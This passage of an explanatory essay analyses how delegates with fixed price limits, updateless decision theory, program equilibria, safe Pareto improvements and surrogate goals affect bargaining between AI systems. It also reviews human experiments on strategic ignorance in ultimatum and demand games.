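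Their example of delegation is a divorce. Each spouse can act cooperatively or aggressively, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so each does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual aggression. Each may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative, and when both spouses do so, they cooperate. The model defines a lawyer entirely by how he responds, so a spouse who could visibly bind herself to respond the same way would be using the same device without paying a lawyer.

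The central theorem is that a suitable set of devices can support any outcome, including a random mixture of outcomes, that gives each player at least what that player could guarantee alone. For two parties haggling over a known gain, these outcomes include every price in the bargaining range. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a better price from a delegate than from any other device.

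In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, both players can submit the same program, which cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

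Under this construction, sending a delegate is no longer equivalent to binding oneself, because the program responds to the other program's text, not its behaviour. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, two such programs would defect against each other if one were in C++ and the other in Python. A buyer's program could similarly offer 90 to one file and 20 to every other. A delegate and a self-bound seller with identical rules would then get different offers if only one of them used that file.

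Programs that simulate their opponents avoid this. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes one for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. These programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike. They also work on opponents that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks, whereas a program that needs a proof of what such an opponent will do may not find one. A buyer could simulate a seller's response to offers of 60, 70, 80 and 90 and see which it accepts. The equivalence argument holds only if the buyer is roughly of this kind and the seller behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real sale.

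### Knowing the value and still refusing

Another part of the objection was the question of why an agent wouldn't "just not do them", without modifying anything. Like the delegate that was free to depart from its floor of 90, an ordinary agent does better by accepting once the buyer has made a final offer that is better for it than no sale.

Updateless decision theory removes the temptation by changing what the agent evaluates. Wei Dai, who also devised the example of the forgetful shopkeeper, proposed the idea in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An updateless agent does not ask which act is best given what it has learned. It asks which policy would have been best before it learned anything, and then does what that policy prescribes. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the procedure formally. For every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the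 agent calculates

EU(*f*) = Σ_E M(*f*, E) · U(E),

where M(*f*, E) is the probability that the course of events E occurs if the agent implements *f*, and U(E) is how good that would be. It finds the mapping *f*\* with the highest total. When it receives an input X, it returns *f*\*(X).

The seller's input is its own value and the buyer's offer. Suppose the seller compares two policies before learning whether its value is 20 or 50. The buyer may be able to read the seller's value and policy. A buyer who can't read them assumes the seller is an ordinary one and offers 50.

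| Seller's policy | Average gain if the buyer can read it | Average gain if the buyer can't |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any price at or above its own value | 0 | 15 |
| Refuse any price below 90 | 55 | 0 |

The seller does better by refusing if the chance that the buyer can read it is above 15/70, or about 21%. It still refuses after it learns that its value is 20 and receives an offer of 60, since its policy already covers that case. Below 21% it accepts, so an updateless seller refuses only when its policy of refusing is likely enough to have influenced the offer.

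An updateless seller's way of deciding gives it the same benefit that an ordinary seller gets from sending a delegate. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that when agents' present choices conflict with the plans they would have made earlier, they have an incentive to modify themselves, which is risky. Sending a delegate with a fixed floor is another way to handle this conflict, and an updateless agent has less need to do either.

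An updateless seller can also choose a floor as if it didn't know its value. A seller that fixed its floor before learning its value chose 67.5, which revealed nothing about that value. An updateless seller can choose 67.5 even after learning its value, if that was the better policy in advance. But it must show the buyer how it chose the floor without revealing the value, whereas a seller that never learned the value can let the buyer inspect its whole memory.

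### When the seller thinks of something new

An agent that chooses a policy in advance may choose badly if it has not considered every relevant possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, examines an agent that later becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of. This differs from learning which of several known possibilities is true.

One example is a game of chicken between Alice and a predictor who moves first but foresees what she will do. Alice gets 0 if she drives straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor drives straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she never will, but a "crazy" predictor always drives straight. If Alice puts the chance of a crazy predictor at *p*, never swerving gives her −10*p* on average, while swerving whenever the predictor drives straight gives her −1.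 She should therefore plan to swerve if *p* exceeds 10%.

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so she plans never to swerve. The predictor drives straight at her, and she realises what she has overlooked. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to the plan and crashes if the predictor is crazy. If she is open-minded, she works out what prior she should have held had she thought of crazy predictors at the start, and follows the best policy under that prior. She swerves if the chance of a crazy predictor under that prior is above 10%. But a normal predictor can foresee this, drive straight to make her think of crazy predictors, and benefit when she swerves.

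Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They would keep that policy and accept that others will sometimes exploit it.

The seller faces a similar choice. Suppose it settled on a floor of 90 without considering that the item might be worth only 80 to the buyer. When the buyer offers 80, the seller considers that possibility. A floor of 90 gains the seller 55 on average from buyers who value the item at 100 and nothing from the others, while a floor of 80 gains it 45 from both. The lower floor would have been better if more than two in eleven buyers, about 18%, value the item at 80. An open-minded seller that believes the share is that high now accepts 80. A buyer who values the item at 100 can then offer 80 just to make the seller consider the possibility, and pay 10 less than the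 original floor.

A delegate that is just a few lines of code with a fixed price of 90 can't reason this way. It holds out against a buyer who only pretends to have a limit of 80, but it also loses every sale to buyers who really would pay no more than that. Macé and colleagues suggest that others may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which could make it a more effective commitment. An agent that is open-minded about most things might therefore send a closed-minded delegate to a particular sale.

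Macé and colleagues leave open how an updateless agent should set its priors, including those about logical and mathematical facts it has not yet worked out. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because bad priors can trap them and they may fail to coordinate with one another. Pressure to commit before the other side does could make the priors worse by leaving less time to think.

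### What the buyer has to check

In practice an agent may not be able to show that it is updateless, or that it has bound itself. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* observes that simple automatic mechanisms can be unambiguous from outside, whereas powerful AI systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains. Researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, for example, and still can't explain most of what it does. A delegate that only compares an offer with 90 is much easier to check than a neural network that has promised to follow the same rule.

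The advantage comes from the delegate being small. A full copy of the principal is as hard to read as the principal, even with the reservation value deleted. If the delegate is small, the buyer must still check what the principal can do if it survives. According to the same analysis, using a simple device doesn't remove the intelligent agent behind it, which may have arranged the surroundings so that it can defect.

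Instead of sending a delegate, a parent could negotiate for itself and hand control of the item to a small program that releases it only on payment of 90. The parent could then promise the buyer a price of 60, but it couldn't deliver the item at that price. The buyer would have to check the program and its control of the item, which is no more than it would have to check with a delegate. Whether to call this self-binding or delegation is mostly a matter of taste.

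The secure hardware that Schlegel and Sun discuss can partly address the worry that the published code may not be the code that runs. They cite measurements on Nvidia's Hopper chips in which the protection slows computation by no more than 7%, so running a large model this way looks practical. But the buyer could know exactly which network is running and still not know what it will do when an offer of 60 arrives. The buyer can find out what the small program will do by reading it.

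### What the parent's code gives away

A parent that shows its code to prove it will hold firm may reveal much more than that. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that some schemes for conditional commitment require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

Suppose the parent has nine other items to sell to the same buyer, each with a hidden value of 20 or 50 and no floor. They earn it an average of 15 each, or 135 in all. If it opens its code to make a floor of 90 believable on a tenth item, it gains 40 there, the difference between 55 and 15. But the buyer now reads the other nine values and offers exactly those, so the parent loses 135. An uninformed delegate for the tenth item would gain the 40 without this loss, provided its floor reveals nothing about the other items. (A parent that could bind itself in all ten sales would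 not need the secrecy.)

Open code is also a risk outside the sale. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Kovarik and colleagues showing that being able to simulate other agents can reduce welfare by enabling new threats. A buyer that can run the parent as often as it likes could try out many threats in private, then make only the one that works.

A principal that keeps its delegate ignorant can show the buyer everything in the delegate without giving away much else. This is a better reason for ignorance than most of those that apply to human negotiators, though ignorance does not make the floor any firmer. Secure hardware may eventually offer another way to limit what the buyer learns. Along lines that Schlegel and Sun suggest, the buyer's inspection program could read the parent inside a protected system, report only whether it would hold to 90,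 and delete what it had read. That would protect the parent's other secrets, but the program would still have to understand the parent.

### Adapting, recovering and making mistakes

A parent that binds itself can follow a rule that uses everything it knows, including what it learns later, while an isolated delegate can use only its mandate and what it learns during the sale. This difference matters most when circumstances change after the delegate leaves.

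Suppose that one time in ten a third party will pay 150 for the item. A principal that has bound itself never to accept less than 90 can still refuse 90 and keep the item for the third party. A delegate that doesn't know about the third party sells for 90, which costs the principal 60 each time the third party appears, or an average of 6 per sale. The principal can avoid this loss by keeping a veto over the finished deal, which does not lower the floor. Isolation therefore needs to block only the interventions that would help the buyer.

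Sending a delegate is safer than binding oneself when the rule contains a mistake. If the principal types 900 instead of 90 into an isolated delegate's mandate, it loses one sale. If it makes the same error while permanently rewriting its own selling procedure, it may lose every later sale too. An agent that binds itself can limit the damage by doing so for one item only, but it must then keep that sale separate from the rest of its reasoning. A delegate provides that separation automatically.

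One commenter in the pizza thread said an advantage of delegation is that the principal can always revoke the delegate's authority later. Revocation makes errors easy to correct, but a buyer who knows it is possible can wait for the principal to relent. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, suggest a compromise for automated negotiators whose binding contracts can't accommodate future events. Their contracts let a party withdraw by paying a penalty fixed in advance.

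A floor could work the same way. Suppose the seller must pay an outsider 70 if it sells below 90. If the item is worth 20 to the seller, selling for 60 would leave it with −10 after the penalty, so it would rather keep the item. The same is true at any price below 90, so the buyer gains nothing by waiting for the seller to give in. But if the item unexpectedly became hazardous and would cost 60 to dispose of, the seller could sell it for 20, pay the penalty and lose 50 instead of 60. This works whether the seller binds itself or is a parent that can overrule its delegate, as long as the buyer can't persuade the outsider to waive the penalty.

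## What if the other side refuses to yield, or sends a delegate of its own?

A floor of 90 earns the seller nothing if the buyer won't pay it. So far the buyer has paid because a gain of 10 is better than no gain. But a buyer may refuse even if they believe that the delegate can't go lower, and a seller who foresees this has no reason to set such a high floor.

### Refusing often enough

Refusing every unfair demand would waste many good deals, so Yudkowsky suggests refusing only some of the time. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it, and one of them demands $6. The other thinks $5 each is fair, so she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, and would have done better to ask for $5.

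In the 20-or-50 sale, the item is worth 100 to the buyer and an average of 35 to the seller. Suppose the buyer considers 67.5 a fair price because it gives each side an average gain of 32.5. A floor of 90 would earn the seller 55 on average if the buyer always paid it, so the buyer pays with a probability just under 32.5/55, or about 0.59. This keeps the seller's average gain slightly below 32.5. The buyer averages about 5.9, and their joint gain falls from 65 to about 38.

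| Seller's floor | Upper limit on the buyer's chance of paying | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.5 | 100% | 32.5 | 32.5 | 65 |
| 75 | 81% | 32.5 | 20.3 | 52.8 |
| 90 | 59% | 32.5 | 5.9 | 38.4 |
| 99 | 51% | 32.5 | 0.5 | 33.0 |

The two sides don't have to agree on what is fair. A seller that sincerely considers 75 fair still makes the sale about four times in five. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises Yudkowsky's older rule for such disagreements, using a "fair set" of outcomes in which a player doesn't feel exploited. Under the older rule, a player may accept less than its fair share if the other side also ends up with less than it would have in the fair deal. A higher price alone doesn't meet this condition, because the seller gains whatever the buyer loses, but the risk of losing the sale makes both worse off.

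Once the seller has fixed a floor of 90, following the rule costs the buyer about 4.1 on average compared with always paying. If the rule instead leads the seller to lower the floor to 67.5, the buyer gains 22.5. The rule is therefore worth having if there is more than about a 15% chance that the seller will foresee it and lower the floor.

Convincing the seller is harder, because when the random draw comes up "refuse", the buyer would rather ignore it and take the 10. The seller also can't tell from one purchase how often the buyer would have refused. The buyer could hand the decision to a small program that uses a public source of random numbers, but the buyer would then be relying on a commitment device much like the seller's. The program must also make only one draw per sale. If the seller's delegate can repeat its offer and get a second draw, the chance of a sale rises to 83% and the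 seller averages almost 46. And if another buyer will always pay 90, the first buyer only loses the item by refusing.

The rule also works less well against a seller that knows its own value when it sets the floor. If that value is 50, the seller gains 17.5 from a price of 67.5. A floor of 90 gains it 40 about 59% of the time, or 23.6 on average, so it will choose 90. A seller whose value is 20 loses more if the sale fails, so it prefers 67.5. To deter both sellers from setting a floor of 90, the buyer would have to pay 90 less than 44% of the time.

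### Does it matter why the seller built the delegate?

A high floor can be fair. If the item is worth 80 to the seller, a price of 90 splits the gain equally. A buyer who assumes that the seller's value is 35 would refuse this price about 41% of the time. The seller could try to prove its value, but an uninformed delegate has no evidence of it.

Refusing a high price deters a seller only if it would have chosen a lower floor had it expected resistance. If a law sets a minimum price of 90, the buyer can't lower it by walking away, so it might as well pay. Whether the delegate knew any better doesn't matter, because if buyers excused uninformed delegates, every seller would want to send one.

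A seller who thinks 80 is fair could also use the buyer's method, sometimes refusing to sell to buyers who think 67.5 is fair, to encourage them to adopt a different standard. Each side is then trying to change the other's standard, and Yudkowsky's rule doesn't determine who should yield. He has said that he was describing properties a solution should have, and that he doesn't know how to derive a solution from first principles.

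### Two delegates with incompatible limits

A buyer can also send a delegate, with a price ceiling instead of a floor. If the seller's floor is 90 and the buyer's ceiling is 60, the delegates cannot agree on any price, and the whole average gain of 65 is lost.

Suppose each principal chooses between 60 and 90 without seeing the other's choice. If the seller sets a floor of 60 and the buyer a ceiling of 90, the delegates agree on the midpoint, 75. The table gives the seller's average gain first and the buyer's second.

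| | Buyer's ceiling 60 | Buyer's ceiling 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's floor 60 | 25, 40 | 40, 25 |
| Seller's floor 90 | 0, 0 | 55, 10 |

This is a version of the game of chicken. The seller does better with a floor of 90 if it thinks the chance that the buyer sets a ceiling of 60 is below 37.5%. The buyer does better with a ceiling of 60 if it thinks the chance that the seller sets a floor of 90 is below 60%. If the seller thinks a ceiling of 60 has a 30% chance and the buyer thinks a floor of 90 has a 50% chance, both choose the tougher limit and there is no sale.

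The two principals would not have clashed if either had seen the other's mandate before writing its own. A buyer who sees that the seller's floor is 90 does best to let its delegate pay 90. They clash because neither principal knows the other's mandate, whether or not the delegates know their own principals' reservation values. Once the delegates are isolated, the mistake can't be corrected, even if the seller's delegate discovers at once that the buyer's ceiling is 60.

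The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of AIs that lock their successors into demanding 60% of a resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's commitment. Suppose each acts at a random moment within the same hour, verification takes six minutes, and an AI that sees the other's commitment in time will yield. They clash if they act within six minutes of each other, which happens 19% of the time. If verification takes an hour, they always clash.

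Making each demand conditional could prevent a clash, but the other side can exploit the condition. For example, the seller's mandate could require 90 unless the buyer has already fixed a lower ceiling, in which case the delegate may accept less. A buyer who reads this clause has a reason to fix a very low ceiling. The Center warns that an AI that anticipates such exploitation may prefer an unconditional demand, even though it risks a clash.

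A delegate could follow Yudkowsky's rule instead of a hard limit. If the buyer's delegate agrees to pay 90 with a probability just under 59%, it still completes some sales with a seller whose floor is 90, whereas a delegate with a ceiling of 60 completes none. The rule only works if at least one side can still accept the other's terms.

### Racing to commit first

If the second side to commit has to yield, each side has a reason to commit first. People who study bargaining between AI systems call this a commitment race. Agents that choose only by the future consequences of their actions are most at risk. They give in to a credible commitment even if the other side made it to exploit them, so others benefit from making such commitments. An agent that takes time to think about fair terms or the other side's likely behaviour may find that the other side has already committed.

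A buyer that can predict the seller's mandate before choosing its own is in effect moving second, even if the seller hasn't written anything yet. Thinking about the other side can therefore hurt an agent in the same way as reading that side's mandate would. This encourages agents to commit when they know least about the situation and about each other.

Commitments meant only for self-defence can also clash. Suppose the seller's AI commits early to refusing any unfair price, and considers anything below 67.5 unfair. The buyer's AI makes the same kind of commitment, but considers anything above 60 unfair. No price is acceptable to both, so they lose an average gain of 65 because their limits differ by 7.5.

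One defence is for the buyer to avoid learning the seller's mandate. If the seller knows that the buyer will set a ceiling of 60 without looking, it does best to set a floor of 60, and the buyer gains 40 instead of 10. The buyer benefits because the seller knows that the buyer can't react, as with a blindfolded driver in the game of chicken. But the seller can refuse to look too. Then neither commitment can influence the other, and each principal must again guess the other's mandate.

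Yudkowsky offered his rule as a reply to this problem. He argues that commitment races arise only between agents that respond foolishly to anyone who appears committed, and that sufficiently intelligent agents would not reward a demand just because it came first. His rule removes that reward if the other side can foresee the rule. But sales are still lost if a seller has already fixed its floor without foreseeing the rule, or expects buyers to abandon the rule. Much of the disagreement about how serious commitment races are is over whether advanced AIs would share a policy of this kind.

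### Making a clash less costly

A principal can try to reduce the damage when demands clash without changing what its delegate demands. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, however they would have bargained originally.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both commissions raise one. If only one demands the desert, its country gets a payoff of 2 and the other gets 0. If neither demands it, each gets 1. If both demand it, they go to war and each gets −3.

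The two governments can improve on this arrangement even if they have no idea how likely a war is. They tell their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as being as bad as war. Since the commissions face the same choices and, from their point of view, the same stakes, they should demand the desert whenever they would have before. But if both demand it, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and no other outcome changes.

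This argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each government must also make its instruction conditional on the other giving a matching one. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed rival.

A similar arrangement could help with the floor of 90 and the ceiling of 60. The principals might agree that if their delegates deadlock, the sale will go ahead at 67.5. But if the principals set the limits themselves and know about this fallback, the seller always does best with a floor of 90 and the buyer with a ceiling of 60. Every sale then happens at 67.5, so the change is not safe, because a seller that would otherwise have got 90 is worse off.

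The delegates would preserve the original demands only if they chose the limits and treated a deadlock as if it meant no sale. Keeping the fallback secret from them might achieve this. It would be a more cooperative use of a delegate's ignorance than hiding a reservation value, since it would protect both sides from a clash without making either delegate tougher. It could fail, though, if a capable delegate guessed that a fallback exists. Oesterheld and Conitzer's commissions need no secrecy, because they include instructions for evaluating a clash.

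Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe a method that works even if everyone judges the cost of a clash correctly. In this sale, the two principals would first agree to trade even if their mandates clash, but to give the whole gain, an average of 65, to an outside investor. A clash still earns them nothing, so they have the same reasons as before to avoid one. The investor pays in advance for the chance of receiving the 65. If it expects a clash with 22.5% probability (the rate in the mixed equilibrium of the table above), it should pay up to about 14.6. If the investor pays that much and the principals split it equally, each gains about 7.3 whether or not their mandates clash.

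The principals must sell this contract before making any other commitments, because commitments that made a clash more likely would raise its price. The investor must have no influence over the bargaining. The principals must also learn nothing about each other from the price, so someone might have to hold the money until the bargaining is over.

### When would each side agree?

Each side may reject a change that benefits everyone if it fears that accepting will weaken its position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) examine this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, which considers programs that can read each other's code. Each program starts with an ordinary bargaining strategy. If these strategies produce a bad outcome and both programs are willing to renegotiate, they look for an improvement that both accept. If they find none, they keep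 the original outcome.

In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first assistant's principal gets a payoff of 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second's gets the reverse. Slot 3 gives each principal 1, and failing to meet gives both nothing. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, they can fall back on slot 3. Accepting slot 3 doesn't encourage the other side to be stubborn, because the other principal gets no more from it than from conceding.

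DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee itself the worst payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1. In an ordinary sale, the guarantee adds nothing, because a seller who concedes everything sells at its reservation value and gains no more than it would from no deal. The guarantee is more useful when conflict is worse than surrender. If a failed sale would lead to a lawsuit costing each side 20, the two could agree to walk away without suing.

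The result assumes that neither side expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues did this work, now questions that assumption. An agent might bargain harder against anyone who uses these methods, without checking the details of their program. The Center also says that one of the paper's algorithms needs revision because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The Center suggests making the offer only if the other side does not bargain harder, but has not yet formally confirmed that this works.

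The parties may also disagree about which of several safe improvements to use. In the sale, the seller would prefer a fallback price of 80 and the buyer one of 55. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a party can often accept whichever improvement the other proposes and still benefit, since any of them removes the worst outcome. But a party may hold out for a better one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing side payments made improvements available more often but tended to make choosing between them harder.

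### Surrogate goals

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a related proposal, in which an agent adds a goal it doesn't originally care about, in the hope that others will threaten that goal instead of its real ones. The new goal might be to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact size. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann published the first account and coined the term "surrogate goal" in 2017.

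Suppose a buyer threatens to ruin the seller's other stock unless the seller's delegate accepts 40. Carrying out the threat would cost the seller 30 and the buyer 5. Now suppose the seller sends a delegate that is as troubled by the creation of the platinum sphere as by the loss of the stock, and the buyer could make the sphere for 4. If the delegate is equally likely to give in to either threat, the buyer does better to threaten to make the sphere, because that threat would cost less to carry out. The buyer still wins the same concessions, but if the delegate refuses and the buyer follows through, the seller loses nothing it originally cared about.

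The delegate has to take the two threats equally seriously. If it gives in to the sphere threat too rarely, the buyer will go back to threatening the stock, but if it gives in too readily, it will attract threats that nobody would otherwise make. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* notes that the right balance is hard to find when the threatener has private information about how much it stands to lose from its threats.

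An irrevocable floor also discourages threats, since the delegate can't give in. But a buyer who has already committed to ruining the stock will still do damage. A surrogate goal protects the seller in that case, but it requires a delegate that has some discretion and understands how much its principal has at stake. That is nearly the opposite of an uninformed delegate with a fixed mandate.

### Which comes first, the demand or the protection?

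Both proposals could encourage tougher bargaining, much as insurance can encourage risk-taking. A seller that would normally set a floor of 80 might set 90 if it knows that a clash will do little harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two requirements that would each rule this out. The weaker one is that an agent make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part in the arrangement. The stricter one is that the agent make the demand it would have chosen if it had known in advance the other side would not take part.

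An agent can meet the first requirement but not the second. For example, it might demand 60% from everyone because it expects most others to take part, but would demand only 50% if it knew they wouldn't. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter requirement is necessary.

An agent may need to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. A successor that already has the goal dislikes threats against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. A principal that sets the demands first has no such reason, because it knows that threats will target a goal it doesn't care about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* classifies delegating future bargaining decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal as a partial commitment, since the successor still has to choose what to demand.

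An isolated delegate with a floor of 90 reverses this order. The principal chooses the demand first, and if the principal later finds a safe improvement that the buyer would accept, it can't tell the delegate to use it.

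## How do people react to limited mandates and chosen ignorance?

A buyer following Yudkowsky's rule turns down some high prices to deter sellers from setting them. People turn down unfair offers even from strangers they will never meet again. The standard demonstration is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive share, but many responders reject small shares, partly because they resent the proposer's apparent intentions. If intentions matter, a negotiator's ignorance might change how people respond even when it doesn't change what they stand to gain.

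### Offers made without knowing

Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, tested reactions to chosen ignorance with 592 people in Cologne, each of whom played once with an anonymous partner. The proposer offers either option A, which pays the proposer €6, or option B, which pays €4. A random draw sets the responder's payoffs. Half the time, A gives the responder €1 and B gives €5, so the players' interests conflict. Otherwise these amounts are reversed, and A is better for both. The responder always knows which case applies and can reject the offer, which leaves both players with nothing.

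In two versions of the experiment, the experimenters decided whether to tell the proposer which case applied. In the others, the proposer could find out for free. Depending on the version, the responder then learned whether the proposer had looked, learned nothing about it, or was left in some doubt. To create that doubt, the experimenters made half of all attempts to look fail and told the responder only whether the proposer knew. The table shows how many responders would accept €1 from a proposer who kept €6.

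| What the proposer knew, and how | Responders who would accept €1 |
|---|---|
| The experimenters told the proposer | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| The experimenters kept the proposer ignorant | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| The proposer chose to look | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| The proposer chose not to look | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| The proposer tried to look and succeeded | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| The proposer either chose not to look or tried and failed | 21 of 31 (68%) |
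| The responder never learned whether the proposer had looked | 8 of 16 (50%) |

Responders were most forgiving when proposers had no choice about being ignorant. These proposers nearly always offered A and earned €5.69 on average, against €5.19 for those whom the experimenters had informed. Responders were harshest towards proposers who had chosen to look and then taken the €6 anyway.

Choosing to stay ignorant fell in between. It seems to have helped more when the responder couldn't be sure it was a choice, but the groups are small, and the difference between 58% and 68% could easily be chance, as could the difference between 40% and 58%. The 35 responders whose proposers had looked provide somewhat better evidence. Only 14 would accept €1, but 21 said they would have accepted it from a proposer who had not looked.

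Whether ignorance pays in this game depends on how often responders accept €1. Suppose they accept every other offer. A proposer who looks, and gives way when interests conflict, earns €6 when interests agree and €4 when they conflict, an average of €5. A proposer who offers A without looking also earns €6 when interests agree, but when they conflict earns €6 if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise. This averages more than €5 only if the chance of acceptance is above two-thirds. At 94% the ignorant proposer averages about €5.81, at 68% about €5.03 and at 58% only €4.75. In the experiment, proposers without the information earned significantly more than those with it when their intentions were in doubt (€5.20 against €4.83), but not when the responder knew that they had chosen ignorance.

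The inspection that makes an uninformed delegate's limit believable also shows that the principal deliberately withheld the information. A human counterparty is then in the same position as the responders who accepted 58% of the time. To get the leniency that people show towards accidental ignorance, the principal would have to hide how the ignorance came about.

People who chose ignorance generally expected it to work. Of the 23 proposers who visibly declined to look, 19 thought a responder would accept €1 from them, but only 10 thought a responder would accept it if they had looked. Twelve of the 23 said they would have offered A even if they had known it left the responder with €1. Only three of the 35 proposers who looked and found that interests conflicted offered A. When responders would never learn whether the proposer had looked, four of 32 proposers stayed ignorant, compared with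 about a quarter in the other versions. Conrads and Irlenbusch conclude that some proposers used ignorance to influence the responder, and perhaps also to spare their own consciences.

The proposers did not know what an offer was worth to the other side, so they could plausibly say that they hadn't meant to be unfair. An uninformed delegate doesn't know its own principal's reservation value, so it can say only that it doesn't know how much its principal is gaining, though the principal who set a floor of 90 may have known.

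Older experiments have had mixed results on whether it helps to know less about the other side. In one that Conrads and Irlenbusch describe, Siegel and Fouraker gave buyers both sides' payoff tables and sellers only their own. The sellers tended to do slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Siegel and Fouraker suggested that sellers who could not form realistic expectations aimed higher and conceded less. Another explanation for such results, from Beisecker, Walker and Bart, is that informed bargainers may concede because they feel their advantage is unfair.

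Roth and Murnighan (1982) studied how the effects of information in bargaining depend on what is known and who knows it, and found that some effects depended on whether both sides knew who knew what. Conrads and Irlenbusch interpret these results as evidence that informed negotiators tend to exploit uninformed ones. Ignorance would presumably hurt a negotiator if it only lowered their expectations, so its effect may depend on what they assume about the missing fact.

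### Declining to see a demand

*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) studies a kind of ignorance that directly changes incentives. Two players each demand a share of 100 points. If the demands total 100 or less, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. One player demands first, and the other may choose beforehand not to see that demand.

If the second player is sure to look at the first player's demand, a selfish first player should demand 99 or 100, because the second player's best response is to take whatever is left. If the second player visibly refuses to look, the first can't apply this pressure. The two are then in effect choosing at the same time, and an equal split is the obvious way to avoid a clash. A buyer might use the same blindfold in a commitment race, and it should work only if the first player knows about it.

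Poulsen and Roos ran four versions of a bargaining game in Copenhagen with 254 people, who kept the same role for 15 rounds but changed partners at random. In the benchmark version, the second player always saw the first player's demand. In the other three, the second player chose whether to see it. In the public version, the second player chose in advance, and the first player learned of the choice before making a demand. In a private version, the second player also chose in advance, but the first player did not learn of the choice before making a demand. In the remaining version, the second player chose only after the first player had made the demand.

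When the choice to look was public, fewer than 40% of second players declined at first, but more than 85% declined by the end. When it was private, most looked from the beginning, and only about 10% were still declining in the later rounds. Players therefore learned to tell useful ignorance from harmful ignorance, although they took longer to see the value of avoiding information than of getting it. They learned this partly from their own earnings, since those who had earned more after declining to look were more likely to decline again.

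| Version and choice | First player's average demand | First player's average earnings | Second player's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, second player declined to look | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Public, second player looked | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Private, second player declined to look | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Private, second player looked | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Second player always saw the demand | 60.2 | 48.9 | 34.6 |

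When the second player publicly refused to look at the first player's demand, nine in ten first players demanded exactly 50. When the second player refused privately, first players demanded about 60 and second players, who hadn't seen that demand, asked for about 49, so their demands often clashed.

A second player who publicly declined to look at the first player's demand earned about 12 points more than one who always saw it. Less than three of those points came from the first player. The rest came from avoiding failed deals, which were common in the benchmark version because second players often punished greedy demands. When the first player demanded 65, about 22% of second players demanded more than the remaining 35, leaving both with nothing. When the first player demanded 80, 70% demanded more than the remaining 20. Second players in the benchmark still earned 34.6 points, far more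 than the one point at most that the theory predicts for selfish players. They therefore had less to gain from not looking than the theory assumes.

People also adjust their limits when the other side might learn them. In an ultimatum experiment by Poulsen and Tan, summarised by Conrads and Irlenbusch, responders set the lowest offer they would accept, and proposers could find it out for free before making an offer. Proposers who looked offered exactly that minimum. About a third didn't look and offered half. Responders set higher minimums when proposers could look than when they couldn't, so having the option to look partly worked against proposers.

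### Binding limits that people set too low

Theory predicts that a responder who can visibly bind herself to refuse low offers will get almost all the money. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested this with 288 students in Jena. Pairs divided €12 in whole euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer received €2 and the responder nothing. Each student played 16 rounds, each against a different person.

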